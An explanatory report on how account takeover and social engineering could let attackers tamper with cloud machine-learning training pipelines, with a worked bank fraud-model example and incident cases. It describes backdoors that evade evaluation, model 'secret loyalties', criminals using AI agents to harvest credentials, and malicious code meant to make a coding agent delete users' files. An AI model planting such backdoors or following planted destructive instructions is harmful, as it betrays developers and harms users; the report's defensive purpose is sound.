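# Account takeover and social engineering as a route to tampering with cloud machine-learning pipelines

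## How a cloud training pipeline works and who can change it

A cloud machine-learning pipeline is a chain of programs and rented storage and computers that turns data and code into a trained model and then runs the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a platform for this called SageMaker, Google sells Vertex AI (which its documentation now calls Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform), and Microsoft sells Azure Machine Learning. People who build models on these platforms usually work on them remotely, and the account they log in with determines what they can read, change or start.

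Account takeover means gaining use of someone else's account, so that the system treats the attacker as its owner. Social engineering, a common way to do this, means deceiving a person into granting access, revealing a secret or approving an action. An attacker can also take over an account without deceiving anyone by obtaining a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password or an access key. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes attacks on training environments by IBM's red team, specialists who attack a system with permission to find its weaknesses. Hawkins names social engineering as a common source of credentials, along with file shares, internal wikis, staff workstations, public code sites and old data breaches. Some environments require no credentials.

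How much damage an intruder can do with the account depends on which parts of the pipeline it reaches.

### From source code to live service

Running such pipelines is called MLOps, short for machine learning operations. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, covers data collection, model development, deployment and monitoring, and stresses that these phases share infrastructure. A weakness in one phase therefore tends to affect adjacent phases too.

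A training pipeline starts from a code repository and a data store. The repository holds the training code, the code that prepares the data and often the file that defines the pipeline itself. Data scientists and engineers write to it. Many teams also run an automated build pipeline, which fetches each code change, tests it and passes it on. *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) warns that because the build pipeline reaches into most parts of a system and nearly every contributor uses it, a contributor can use it to tamper with assets beyond their own clearance. The data are kept in storage buckets (the cloud's version of folders) or database tables, which data engineers and the jobs that clean and merge records can write to. *Towards Secure MLOps* lists web scraping and crowdsourcing among the usual data sources, so some of the raw data come from people with no account.

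Data scientists try out ideas in a notebook, a web page where they write code, run it on a cloud machine and see the result underneath. The owner and anyone who shares the workspace can edit the notebook. Hawkins notes that notebooks can also contain credentials for other services and point to the servers that track experiments. On SageMaker, notebooks also run with their own permissions. According to AWS's *How to use SageMaker AI execution roles*, a private workspace takes the permissions in its creator's profile, while shared workspaces take a common set, and an administrator who edits the common set changes what all the shared workspaces can do.

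A training job runs training code on rented computers. The request that starts the job specifies the code, data, settings and service account (an identity for a program instead of a person). While the job runs, its machine holds the code, the data it has loaded and, according to Hawkins, often credentials for other parts of the training environment. Anyone who can start a job, or edit the code it fetches or the data it reads, can change its output.

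Most jobs then run to the end with their initial settings, but this is becoming less common. *Interactive Training 2* (2026) presents a system that lets a researcher or an AI agent adjust a run in progress. In its example, a researcher lowers the learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model) from 3×10⁻⁵ to 2×10⁻⁵ and lets the job continue. The training loop applies such requests one at a time at set points, and a journal records each request with its source and result. Developers choose which settings to expose and can hide dangerous ones from the agent. Such a change affects the model but leaves the repository untouched, so a reviewer would have to look for it in the journal.

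At the end, the job writes model artefacts, the files that training produces, such as the weights, the configuration or a packaged model, to artefact storage, which is commonly another bucket. The job therefore needs write permission. AWS lists permissions to read, write and list storage as required to create a training job, whereas setting up a finished model for deployment needs only read permission. People with general storage permissions can write to the same bucket, and a file that someone uploads by hand can have the same name as one that a job produced.

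An experiment tracker usually sits alongside the artefacts and records the settings, datasets and scores of each run. Any account that can edit the tracker can change these records. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains why the original record cannot be replaced. An engineer who loses the build log of ordinary software can in principle rebuild the program and get the log back, but training is not deterministic, so a second run does not reproduce the first. The original record is therefore the only authoritative account of how the model was made.

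The model registry lists the model versions approved or considered for use, and it usually points to files stored elsewhere. Data scientists add candidates and reviewers approve them, though in many organisations programs do some of the adding and approving. Because the registry entry and the file it points to are separate, both need protection.

The last stage is the live service, or endpoint, where other programs send inputs and get predictions. Release engineers and deployment programs can change which model runs there. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes a gate before this stage, where a model must pass automated performance tests and a manual review. On Google's platform, the program that serves predictions runs by default under an account that can read the model's files, and Google Cloud tells customers not to rely on that account for anything else. A break-in at this stage would therefore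 give the intruder little power over the earlier stages if the customer has kept the default.

### Accounts, keys and tokens

The platform authenticates and authorises every read and write in this chain. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorisation establishes whether that identity may do what it requests. In an example from AWS, a user who wants to download a private file must have credentials that show both who the user is and that the user may have the file, or AWS denies the request. An attacker who has taken over an account passes authentication as its owner, so authorisation, working as designed, lets the attacker do whatever the owner may do.

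A service account is an account that belongs to a program rather than an employee. Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview* explains that a service account can hold permissions, as an employee's account does, but is also a resource on which other accounts can hold permissions, including permission to use it. This matters for tampering because an employee can make changes through any service account that he or she is allowed to use. To find out what an employee can change, an administrator therefore has to check the employee's own permissions, the service accounts the employee is allowed to use, and the permissions of each of those accounts. Amazon's nearest equivalent is a role, a set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily.

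Google also creates and manages some service accounts itself, called service agents, so that its services can act on a customer's resources. They are easy to overlook, but Google Cloud runs a customer's training code as a service agent by default, and the platform's default service agent can reach both Cloud Storage and BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Google recommends custom service accounts to customers who want to let many people launch jobs in one project but limit each person's jobs to a particular table or bucket. Even with a custom account, the default account still fetches the packaged software that a job runs in, and a service agent still handles the data for bulk predictions.

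Amazon's counterpart is the service-linked role. The one for AWS's job-queuing service can manage SageMaker training jobs and pass customers' own roles to those jobs. Google has added a separate kind of identity for AI agents, which lasts as long as the agent does.

Credentials differ mainly in how long they work. Passwords and access keys are long-lived, and on AWS they do not expire. A service account key is the private half of a cryptographic key pair, and anyone who obtains one gains "full access to all resources to which the service account has access", according to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*. Temporary credentials on AWS last from a few minutes to several hours. Session tokens matter most for account takeover. A system issues one after login, and it works without a new login until it expires or someone revokes it.

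A short lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a copied token. It does much less against an attacker who controls the account, because AWS lets a user request new credentials before the old ones expire, as long as the user still has permission to do so.

### Borrowing a job's permissions

Much of what an employee can change in a training pipeline does not appear among the employee's own permissions, because of how a job gets its identity.

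A data scientist asks the platform to start a training job and names a service account for it. The platform checks that the data scientist may create jobs and may use that service account. It then starts a machine and gives the code that runs there access to short-lived credentials for the service account. When the code opens a table or writes a file, the storage service checks the service account's permissions, not the data scientist's.

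AWS gives the example of a user called Alice, who has no permissions in S3, Amazon's storage service. If she can pass a role with storage permissions to another service, that service can read and write in S3 while it runs her job. She passes the role by naming it in her request, and the service then takes it on. The service first checks that she has permission to pass roles, which an administrator can restrict to an approved list. If the list is too broad, Alice can use a job to do things the company doesn't allow her to do directly.

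In Google Cloud, an account with the Service Account User role can attach a service account to a machine or a job, and code running there can then obtain the service account's credentials. An account with the Service Account Token Creator role can obtain short-lived credentials directly, without a job. Google Cloud treats this difference as important, and it is important when the program is fixed, because someone who can only attach a service account to the program gains only what the program does with it. In custom training, however, the person who starts the job also supplies the code, so the right to attach a service account comes close to the right to act as it.

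Letting jobs borrow a service account's permissions is better than giving every data scientist standing permissions on every table and bucket that any of their jobs might use. But the arrangement depends on checking that users are allowed to attach the service account they choose. Google Cloud lists services that once lacked this check, so users might gain "elevated, non-obvious permissions". They include Dataflow, which processes data in bulk, and the managed version of Apache Airflow, a scheduler that many data teams use to run their pipelines. Airflow users could attach any service account in the project. Google now requires the check, but organisations that had users without the permission keep the old behaviour until an administrator switches it off.

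A borrowed identity is only as useful to an attacker as its permissions allow, and the ready-made roles and policies are broad. Google's default service accounts automatically receive the Editor role, which covers a whole project. AWS calls its full-access policy for SageMaker "fairly broad". That policy allows reading and writing in buckets and files with "sagemaker" or "aws-glue" in the name, so whether a job can overwrite a file may depend on the file's or bucket's name. A newer AWS policy for job roles lets one identity read data from storage, track experiments and publish model packages, which covers most of the stages between the training data and the registry.

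Most measurements of excess permissions come from outside machine learning. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) compared the permissions developers had granted to serverless applications (small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand) with those the code needed. It found that 18.8% of the applications had unnecessary permissions that would let an intruder gain further ones, and 12 applications had unused permissions of a kind that helps intruders evade defences. Training pipelines may be better or worse, but they use the same permission systems, and their developers face the same temptation to grant too much so that a job will run.

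### Tampering and theft

An intruder who can write to the pipeline can breach its integrity, the property that data, code and models have not been changed without authorisation. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), defines the integrity of an AI system as its freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise its outputs or behaviour. The report takes the term from information security's standard trio of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and availability means that systems run when people need them. An intruder who can read a model can steal it, which breaches confidentiality but leaves the owner's copy working as well as before.

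Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into model sabotage, which degrades what a model can do, and model subversion, which embeds behaviour that makes the model itself advance the attackers' interests. Subversion ranges from a systematic political bias, through backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition is met), to what they call sophisticated secret loyalties, where a model would scheme for the attacker across many situations without any trigger. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect because benchmarks pick up the drop in performance. They also consider a general bias easy to detect, because it shows up whenever someone asks about the subject. A backdoor, however, can stay inactive through the whole evaluation. Their threat model excludes attacks on training infrastructure that merely slow development, although they think such attacks are quite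 plausible. Wasting someone's training run is still sabotage in the ordinary sense, and any account that can cancel jobs can do it.

Stealing a model and tampering with one require different permissions. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* lists separate permissions for exporting a model, uploading one, updating a dataset, creating a training job and deploying to an endpoint. An account with only the export permission can steal a model but cannot alter it. The platform's administrator role includes all five permissions, so an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can do both. Theft moves a large file out of the company, but altering a dataset or replacing a model file does not, so a system that only monitors data leaving the network will not detect the tampering. A company cannot take back a stolen copy, but it can recover from tampering by restoring an earlier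 version if it knows which one was clean.

An attacker can also combine account takeover with the poisoning of public data. Banerjee and Aarne open with a hypothetical attack in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence operatives use targeted phishing to steal the credentials of several engineers at a leading AI company. The operatives use the accounts only to study how the company filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned examples that will pass the filters, and the company collects those examples itself. An attacker would need write access for the other routes that worry Banerjee and Aarne: poisoning the mostly private data used in later training stages, and swapping a finished model for a poisoned one.

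Their judgement of who would attempt tampering is about the most advanced general-purpose models and needs some adjustment for others. They rank states as the most likely attackers and do not count financially motivated criminals among the main candidates, because tampering pays badly compared with theft or ransomware. That reasoning is much weaker for a model used to stop criminals from taking money.

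### An example: a bank's fraud-detection model

Suppose a bank uses a model to score card payments for fraud and retrains it every night. Shortly after midnight, a data-preparation job reads the day's payments, adds customers' fraud reports and writes a training table. A training job then fetches the current code from the repository, trains a model on the table, saves the model file to artefact storage and enters it in the registry as a candidate. Before morning, a deployment program tests the candidate on a fixed set of past payments. If the candidate scores no worse than the model in service, the program marks it as approved and puts it live, ordinarily without anyone looking at it.

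Each of the three programs has its own service account. Twenty people can write to some part of the pipeline: twelve data scientists, five data engineers and three platform engineers.

| Identity | Permissions | Can alter directly | Can alter by borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist (12) | Edit training code and notebooks; start jobs as the training account | Training code, notebooks | Model files, candidate entries in the registry |
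| Data engineer (5) | Edit preparation code; start jobs as the data-preparation account | Preparation code | Training table |
| Platform engineer (3) | Set permissions and the schedule; edit the deployment program; use all three service accounts | Permissions, schedule, deployment program | Everything the three service accounts can alter |
| Data-preparation service account | Read payments and fraud reports; write the training table | Training table | Nothing |
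| Training service account | Read code and the training table; write model files; add candidates to the registry | Model files, candidate entries | Nothing |
| Deployment service account | Read model files; approve versions; replace the live model | Approvals in the registry, live service | Nothing |

Only the three platform engineers can use the account that replaces the live model, but all twenty people can affect the next day's model. An attacker with a data engineer's account can change the preparation code so that some fraudulent payments enter the training table as honest ones. An attacker with a data scientist's account can edit the training code. The real nightly job then produces the altered model, starting at the usual time under the right service account.

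Keeping the three service accounts separate does give the bank some protection. A training job cannot approve its own output, so an altered candidate still has to pass the deployment program's test. Crude sabotage would probably fail that test, because the candidate would score worse on the past payments. A backdoor that lets through one unusual kind of payment might not change the score at all if the test set has no payments of that kind.

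A training job can also bypass the test by overwriting the model file of a version already in the registry, because the bank's set-up does not limit the training account to writing new files. The registry entry and its approval stay the same, and the next time the live service restarts, it loads a file that the deployment program never tested.

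## Incident reports of account takeover by deception and stolen credentials

An attacker who wants to alter the bank's fraud-detection model first needs one of the twenty employee accounts or a credential for one of the three service accounts. Incident reports show how attackers get this access. Incident-response firms write most of these reports, and victims and journalists write the rest. Five methods recur in the intrusions of 2025 and 2026: phone calls from impostors, fake login pages, misuse of genuine sign-in approvals, malware that copies credentials, and keys that developers left in code.

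### How attackers obtain credentials

Many companies use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code or an approval on a phone. It stops an attacker who has only the password, but all five methods can get round it, for different reasons.

In one form of phone impersonation (voice phishing, or "vishing"), the attacker calls a help desk and poses as an employee. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025, describes a criminal group that persuaded help desks to reset employees' passwords and multi-factor authentication. The reset lets the attacker past multi-factor authentication, and the real employee discloses nothing and may not notice at first. Google Cloud reports that callers deceive government help desks in the same way and also get staff to enrol unauthorised devices.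 Help desks would catch many of these callers by calling the employee back on a number already on file.

Attackers also pose as the help desk and call employees. One group used such calls to get employees to authorise a genuine data-export tool, which then copied out the company's customer records. The employee's login was real, and the attacker gained the access that the employee had authorised for the tool. A company can prevent this by letting only administrators approve new tools.

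A fake login page can defeat multi-factor authentication by relaying an employee's login to the real site. The employee enters a password and then a code, and the fake page passes both on. The real site then issues a session token, which the attacker keeps. The token is more useful than the password because it is issued after the multi-factor check. Phishing-resistant authentication, such as a passkey, prevents this. The employee's device produces a cryptographic proof that is bound to the real site, so a fake site cannot relay it. Criminals can buy fake pages ready-made. After the FBI warned in May 2026 about one such kit, Kali365, Biometric Update's *FBI warning on Kali365 phishing kit exposes limits of weaker authentication* noted that these kits come with templates, automation and instructions, which opens the method to less skilled attackers.

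Some attackers need no fake page because they get an employee to approve a real login. In the simplest version, the attacker tries to log in with a stolen password, and the employee approves the prompt that appears on their phone. A less familiar version uses device codes, which let people log in on equipment without a convenient keyboard. The attacker starts a login and persuades the employee to enter the resulting code on the genuine Microsoft page. Microsoft (2026) explains that this approval issues a token to a program the attacker controls. Because the site is real, an employee who checks the web address will find nothing wrong, and even a passkey will work normally. Administrators can switch device codes off for people who don't need them.

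Malware on an employee's computer can copy the tokens and keys stored there. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes two such programs, SANDCLOCK and DUSTMAKER, from a criminal group called TeamPCP. The group used SANDCLOCK in March and April 2026 to steal cloud and developer credentials. SANDCLOCK's successor, DUSTMAKER, targets automated build pipelines, where many credentials belong to programs. Multi-factor authentication does not protect those credentials, because no person is present to approve the login.

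Keys left in code can stay useful to an attacker for years. Google Cloud reports that an intrusion in late 2025 began with AWS access keys that investigators suspect had leaked in 2022. Other intruders used stolen GitHub tokens to read private code, where they found more tokens for applications and databases.

A key can also become more dangerous when its provider lets it access more services. Google told developers for over a decade that its API keys, which programs use to call services such as Google Maps, were not secret, so developers put them in public web pages. Google then let the same keys access Gemini, its AI service. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon scanned millions of websites and found nearly 3,000 such keys that now worked on Gemini, where anyone who had a key could read uploaded files and run up charges. Google told The Hacker News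 (2026) that it had begun to detect and block leaked keys used in this way.

### Deceived employees in 2026

Microsoft's report of September 2026 describes a series of intrusions that began in May. The attackers called or messaged employees on their personal phones, claimed to be from the company's help desk, and told them that their passkey or other login settings needed an urgent update. The passkey was usually a pretext. The attackers directed the employees to a fake login page or persuaded them to approve a device code.

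In one intrusion, the attacker signed in to an employee's account from a device the company did not manage and passed the multi-factor check a minute later. After two minutes the attacker was listing the applications available to that employee, and by the sixteenth minute had signed in to the company's virtual desktop portal and an internal business application. The session lasted about an hour. Microsoft could tell from the sign-in records that the session requested access to documents, but not whether anyone opened or downloaded one.

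The intruders also registered their own phone number or authenticator app on the stolen account so they could pass later checks without the employee. Changing only the password leaves that method and any live sessions in place, so Microsoft advises also revoking the sessions and removing the added methods. In another Microsoft case, the intruder seems to have registered an authenticator days before using it.

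Microsoft saw these intruders collect mail and files, and reports no change to any machine-learning system. Their route would matter to the bank mainly if its data scientists used the same single sign-on (one login for many applications) for mail and the cloud platform. An intruder who stole a session to read mail could then also use it to start a training job.

Microsoft (2026) reported in May 2026 on a real attack by a group it calls Storm-2949. The group deceived selected users into giving up credentials for Microsoft's login service, and in a second phase used that access against the victim's cloud infrastructure. These two phases make up the first half of the route to a training pipeline.

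The security firm ReliaQuest fell for almost the same deception as the victims in the passkey cases but lost much less. On 17 August 2026 it posted a public warning about a campaign by ShinyHunters, an extortion group. On 22 August, according to ReliaQuest (2026), callers phoned several of its employees and posed as a named member of its security team. One employee entered a password on a fake page and approved the prompt on their phone. This gave the attacker a brief session on the dashboard from which employees open their applications. The attacker tried to open some of them but failed each time, because ReliaQuest's systems accept only the company's own devices. ReliaQuest then ended the sessions, expired the password and reset every authentication factor.

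ShinyHunters claimed a bigger success and published screenshots. Muncaster (2026), in *ReliaQuest Rejects Compromise Claims After ShinyHunters Incident*, quotes another security firm, SOCRadar, which concluded that the group's posts "do not substantiate the breach claim". This only partly supports ReliaQuest's account, because SOCRadar was judging the attackers' posts. The details of what the attacker could reach come from ReliaQuest, which was both the victim and the investigator and ends its write-up by promoting its own security product. Its account is still plausible, because a check on the device is separate from a check on the person, and a deceived employee cannot easily help an attacker pass the device check over the phone.

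*Levi Strauss Breach Began With Social Engineering of 3 Employees* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that hackers deceived three employees of the clothing company and stole corporate data. *Russian APT Poses as Employee of Hacked Firm* (Arghire, 2026) describes how Star Blizzard, a group with links to Russia, stole data and identities from one American organisation in late 2025 and used them to deceive and break into another. Employees may therefore receive convincing messages sent under a real person's identity even if their own company has not been breached.

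Of these cases, the one at 1Password, which makes a password manager, involved the type of account closest to a training pipeline. Jones (2026), in *1Password says hacker breached employee GitHub account and stole limited customer data*, reported on 30 November that the company had confirmed the compromise of source code but said that customers' vaults were secure. Many companies keep their code on GitHub, including training code. At the bank, an attacker with such an account could alter the next night's training run unless a second person had to approve code changes.

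### Thefts at machine speed

*Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (Riley, 2026) reports that investigators traced the theft Google described on 8 September 2026 to a suspected criminal who first broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure. There the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot with written instructions for a group of AI agents, which scanned for credentials and collected them. The agents handled technical problems without an operator and compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The Hacker News specifies that the credentials belonged to third parties. As far as the published account goes, the theft did not involve fresh deception for each credential.

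Google said at the time that it had not seen a fully autonomous attack on real targets. By 16 November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) was describing attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks.

Six hours matters because temporary credentials expire. Expiry is a good defence against a thief who doesn't look at a stolen token until the next day, but a much weaker one against software that tries each token as soon as it finds it. A theft that begins in the evening could also be over before anyone at the company starts work, and the bank's nightly training run happens during those hours.

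Google Cloud describes a slower case in which attackers got closer to a pipeline's controls. They went from a developer's local environment to full administrator access to the victim's cloud in less than 72 hours, using a language model to automate the search for credentials. They abused the trust between an automated build pipeline and the cloud platform, which accepted the pipeline's statement of its identity and gave it permissions on that basis, so no employee had to log in. At the bank, these attackers would have had at least the power of a platform engineer. Least privilege for the build pipeline would have limited the damage, since a build pipeline rarely needs to administer a whole cloud account.

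### Machine-learning developers as targets

Some attackers target people who build with AI. In March 2026 TeamPCP poisoned LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that programs use to call models from different providers. Such a gateway is attractive to attackers because it usually handles the keys to all of those providers. Riley reports that the group then carried out large compromises of PyPI, npm and Docker Hub, public registries where developers get packaged software. It also published altered copies of programs that connect AI models to other tools, and put malicious code into GitHub repositories that AI coding assistants copy.

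This is tampering with machine-learning software, but the reported purpose was theft. The Hacker News reports that the group sells the stolen data directly or works with ransomware and extortion gangs. If a developer or build pipeline at a company that trains models installs the altered package, it steals credentials, and whoever obtains them can do what the developer or pipeline could do.

*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a group Google tracks as UNC6993 ran a fake portal for people who wanted to join a community of language-model users. Visitors pasted in data that contained a live access token, which let the group bypass their passwords and multi-factor login.

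Accounts of training staff at a named AI company being deceived are much harder to find. The deceived employees in the cases above worked for a clothing company, a security firm and the mostly unnamed customers of large vendors. AI companies' staff are probably not immune to the same calls, and Banerjee and Aarne's hypothetical attack starts with engineers at an AI company, but the evidence that the method works comes from other industries.

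### How common each way in is

Google's incident-response firm, Mandiant, publishes the most detailed breakdown of how intrusions begin. Across all the intrusions it investigated in 2025, software flaws were the most common way in, at 32%, followed by voice phishing at 11%, according to Google's summary of *M-Trends 2026*. Email phishing fell from 14% to 6% in a year.

Cloud intrusions look quite different. SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's figures for all of 2025. Google Cloud's figures cover the second half of that year and include software hosted online by other companies.

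| Way in | Cloud intrusions, 2025 | Cloud and hosted software, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voice phishing | 23% | 17% |
| Email phishing | 15% | 12% |
| Stolen credentials | 16% | 21% |
| Compromise of a third party | 17% | 21% |
| Malicious insider | 14% | 7% |
| Flaw in software | 6% | 2% |
| Source | SecurityWeek | Google Cloud |

Google Cloud reports that identity problems gave attackers access in 83% of its incidents. That figure includes stolen credentials, insiders and attacks that came through a supplier, as well as cases in which someone deceived an employee. Phishing of all kinds accounts for 31%.

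The same report shows the opposite pattern on Google's own cloud, where 44.5% of intrusions into customers' systems in the same six months began with flawed software and 27.2% with weak or absent credentials. The attackers included opportunists who scan the internet for unpatched programs they can exploit to mine cryptocurrency. Mandiant's figures come from organisations that called in investigators or pay for its monitoring. Google Cloud warns that its platform data cover "a subset of observed activity" and may not represent all customers.

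Cisco Talos reported phishing in over a third of its cases in the first quarter of 2026, about twice the combined share of voice and email phishing in Mandiant's figures for all intrusions in 2025. The two firms' figures cover different periods and different clients, with Talos's clients most often in health care and public administration. A machine-learning team should probably give more weight to the cloud figures than to the general ones, but none of these counts separates training platforms from the rest of the cloud.

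Each count also leaves out intrusions whose starting point was never identified. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* says that Mandiant's general shares cover only investigations "where a vector could be identified", and Talos counts the same way. Phone calls are especially easy to miss. Microsoft found that when a call or text reaches a personal phone, the employee's memory of it is sometimes the only evidence of how the intrusion began. If the employee is embarrassed and keeps quiet, the cause may never be identified. Voice phishing could therefore be more common than the percentages suggest.

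A company's products also affect which attacks it can observe. *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* describes the passkey pretext as seen by Okta, which provides login services. Okta had not directly observed any Microsoft account being compromised, because the phishing kit it examined could not handle logins that pass through Okta. Microsoft investigated several such compromises among its own customers. Neither account is wrong, but someone who read only Okta's would underestimate the campaign's success.

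Counts of attempts have a different weakness, which is that they do not show how often attempts succeed. Microsoft (2026) detected about 7.6 billion phishing emails in the second quarter of 2026, and found that malicious calls over Teams, its workplace chat and calling program, had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. The growth in calls fits the rise in Mandiant's cases, but Microsoft sells the products that detect these attempts.

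### What intruders do with AI accounts

Many intruders who gain access to a company's AI account simply run models at the company's expense or sell that use to others, a practice called LLMjacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (November 2026) puts the cost to victims at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports charges of more than $100,000 a day in some cases, with victims in finance, retail, technology and transport across three regions.

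Markovic describes the business behind these bills, in which some criminals break in and others run services that pool the stolen access and resell it to subscribers. One service charges about $60 a month for supposedly unlimited use of the most advanced models, when a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. Google believes the service can make a profit at that price only by using stolen keys. An attacker who supplied the service made more than 500,000 calls to models in under eight hours, and the victim faced nearly a million dollars in costs. The Hacker News repeats a claim from a smaller customer, posted on Reddit, that a stolen Google key had produced $82,314.44 in charges over two days, compared with the usual $180 a month.

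Most of this requires only permission to send inputs to a model, which is not enough to alter it. Some intruders have had wider permissions. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an attacker who used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and high-performance computers inside the victim's cloud, then tried to get more graphics processors. Riley reports that UNC6508, a group with alleged links to China, is suspected of running openly available models inside compromised clouds. An intruder who can rent powerful machines and run programs on them is close to being able to start a training job. Whether the intruder could also change the company's models depends on having access to the models' data and files.

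Other intruders take the models themselves. In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant worked on several extortion cases in which attackers stole proprietary models, source code and prompts from technology, health care and media companies. One group stole drug research and a model from a health care company and threatened to publish both unless the company paid.

These aims fit Google Cloud's figures for cloud-related incidents in the second half of 2025. Intruders targeted data in 73% of incidents, committed fraud or financial theft in 15%, took over computing resources in 5% and used ransomware in 3%. Model tampering has no category, so any case would fall in the remaining 4% or be counted unnoticed in another category. For ordinary criminals, the figures support Banerjee and Aarne's view that tampering pays badly. An intruder who can sell model access the same evening, or demand a ransom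 for a stolen model, has little reason to spend weeks on a backdoor.

Attackers do interfere with systems when they gain directly from it. Google Cloud describes North Korean attackers who used social engineering to get from an employee's personal device to a company's cloud. They then compromised its Kubernetes system, which runs programs across many machines, and stole millions in cryptocurrency. TeamPCP altered software to steal credentials. Criminals would gain in a similar way from altering a fraud-detection model, and the trade in stolen access would help them because they could buy access instead of deceiving an employee themselves.

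The attackers' aims in these reports are also the ones victims are most likely to discover. LLMjacking produces a very large bill, and an extortionist has to contact the victim to get paid. Quieter intruders remain much longer. Google Cloud describes one group that collected source code for at least 18 months before anyone noticed, and another that kept its access for over two years. If someone used a data engineer's stolen session to change which payments the bank's model learns from, no bill or ransom note would follow, and the bank might blame the extra fraud on a model that needed retraining.

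## Incident reports of interference with training jobs and models

Public reports of tampering with a model or its training are much rarer than reports of stolen accounts. The most useful ones from 2024 to 2026 concern an intern at ByteDance, changes to the instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok, and an AI agent that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. None of these cases is publicly known to have begun with someone deceiving an employee.

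### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed a doctoral intern in August 2024. The dismissal became public in October, after posts on Chinese social media described serious damage to the company's model training. ByteDance then confirmed that it had fired an intern who allegedly "maliciously interfered" with training tasks (Fortune, 2024). Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training* quotes the company's statement that the tasks belonged to a research project of its commercial technology team. ByteDance also informed the intern's university and industry associations.

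According to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*, ByteDance dismissed rumours of losses in the millions of dollars and thousands of graphics processors, the chips that do most training. The company maintained that the tampering had not affected its official projects or other business.

In November ByteDance sued the former intern in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing, seeking 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology (TechNode, 2024). ByteDance alleged that the intern had tampered with code in June and July out of dissatisfaction with how the company allocated resources. Chinese companies often sue employees, but Insurance Journal's *China's ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) calls a suit against an intern for such a large sum unusual. The court accepted the case,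 according to the South China Morning Post.

A few days later, a paper that the intern had co-written won an award at a leading machine-learning conference. ByteDance's commercial products and technology department had published it with Peking University (Xu, 2024, *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award*). No ruling or settlement appears to have become public since, so the account is still mainly ByteDance's claim in a lawsuit. The target is also uncertain. Digital Watch describes disrupted training of a large language model, but ByteDance mentioned only a research project in its October statement, and the prize-winning paper from the same part of the company was about generating images.

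If the allegations are true, the ByteDance intern committed sabotage, but nobody has accused the intern of planting a backdoor. The dates suggest that ByteDance took some time to stop the tampering, since the intern allegedly made changes in two different months and was dismissed in a third.

An attacker with the intern's session token could have changed the same code. Code review that requires a second person to approve each change to shared training code would prevent both a resentful employee and an attacker with one stolen account from completing a change alone. Least privilege would also help, because an intern rarely needs permission to edit code that other people's training jobs run.

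The ByteDance case is good evidence that ordinary permissions can be enough to disrupt training, but weaker evidence that an outsider with the same permissions would succeed. An insider knows which file matters, what a normal change looks like and when colleagues are likely to check the results. An attacker who took over an account by phone has to learn all this during a session that may last an hour. The attacker is also easier to detect at login than an insider, because they may be using an unfamiliar device.

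### Changes to instructions and released code

A company can also change a model's behavior without training it, by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two incidents involving Grok's system prompt in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation.

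In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt early on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change had circumvented the company's review process. xAI promised further checks to stop employees editing the prompt without review, a monitoring team on duty at all hours, and publication of the prompts.

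xAI did not name the person responsible for the May change or explain how the review failed. Its remedy implies that an employee did it, but an outsider with an employee's account could have left much the same public evidence. The episode does show that a review rule protects a model only if the system enforces it. If some accounts can write directly to the live prompt, review is a custom that a thief need not follow.

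In July 2025, Amazon released a version of Amazon Q, a coding assistant that runs inside a code editor, that contained unauthorised malicious code. The American research organisation MITRE gives the dates in *ATLAS* (2026), its public database of attacks on AI systems. On 13 July, someone used a GitHub token with too broad a scope to add the code to the Amazon Q repository. The code was meant to start an AI agent with instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped it to users on 17 July, identified the problem on 23 July and had withdrawn the release by 25 July. The code contained a syntax error, and Amazon found that it had not run.

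The attacker in this case changed software around a model, not the model itself, but an attacker could reach the bank's training code by the same route. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the change at Amazon, which was in the repository for four days before the release and in use by customers for six more before anyone at the company identified it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

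Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 that an intruder had gained access to part of its production infrastructure. Its public site holds models, datasets and Spaces (small hosted applications), and many training pipelines start from files that developers download there. An intruder who could alter a popular model there could therefore affect many companies at once.

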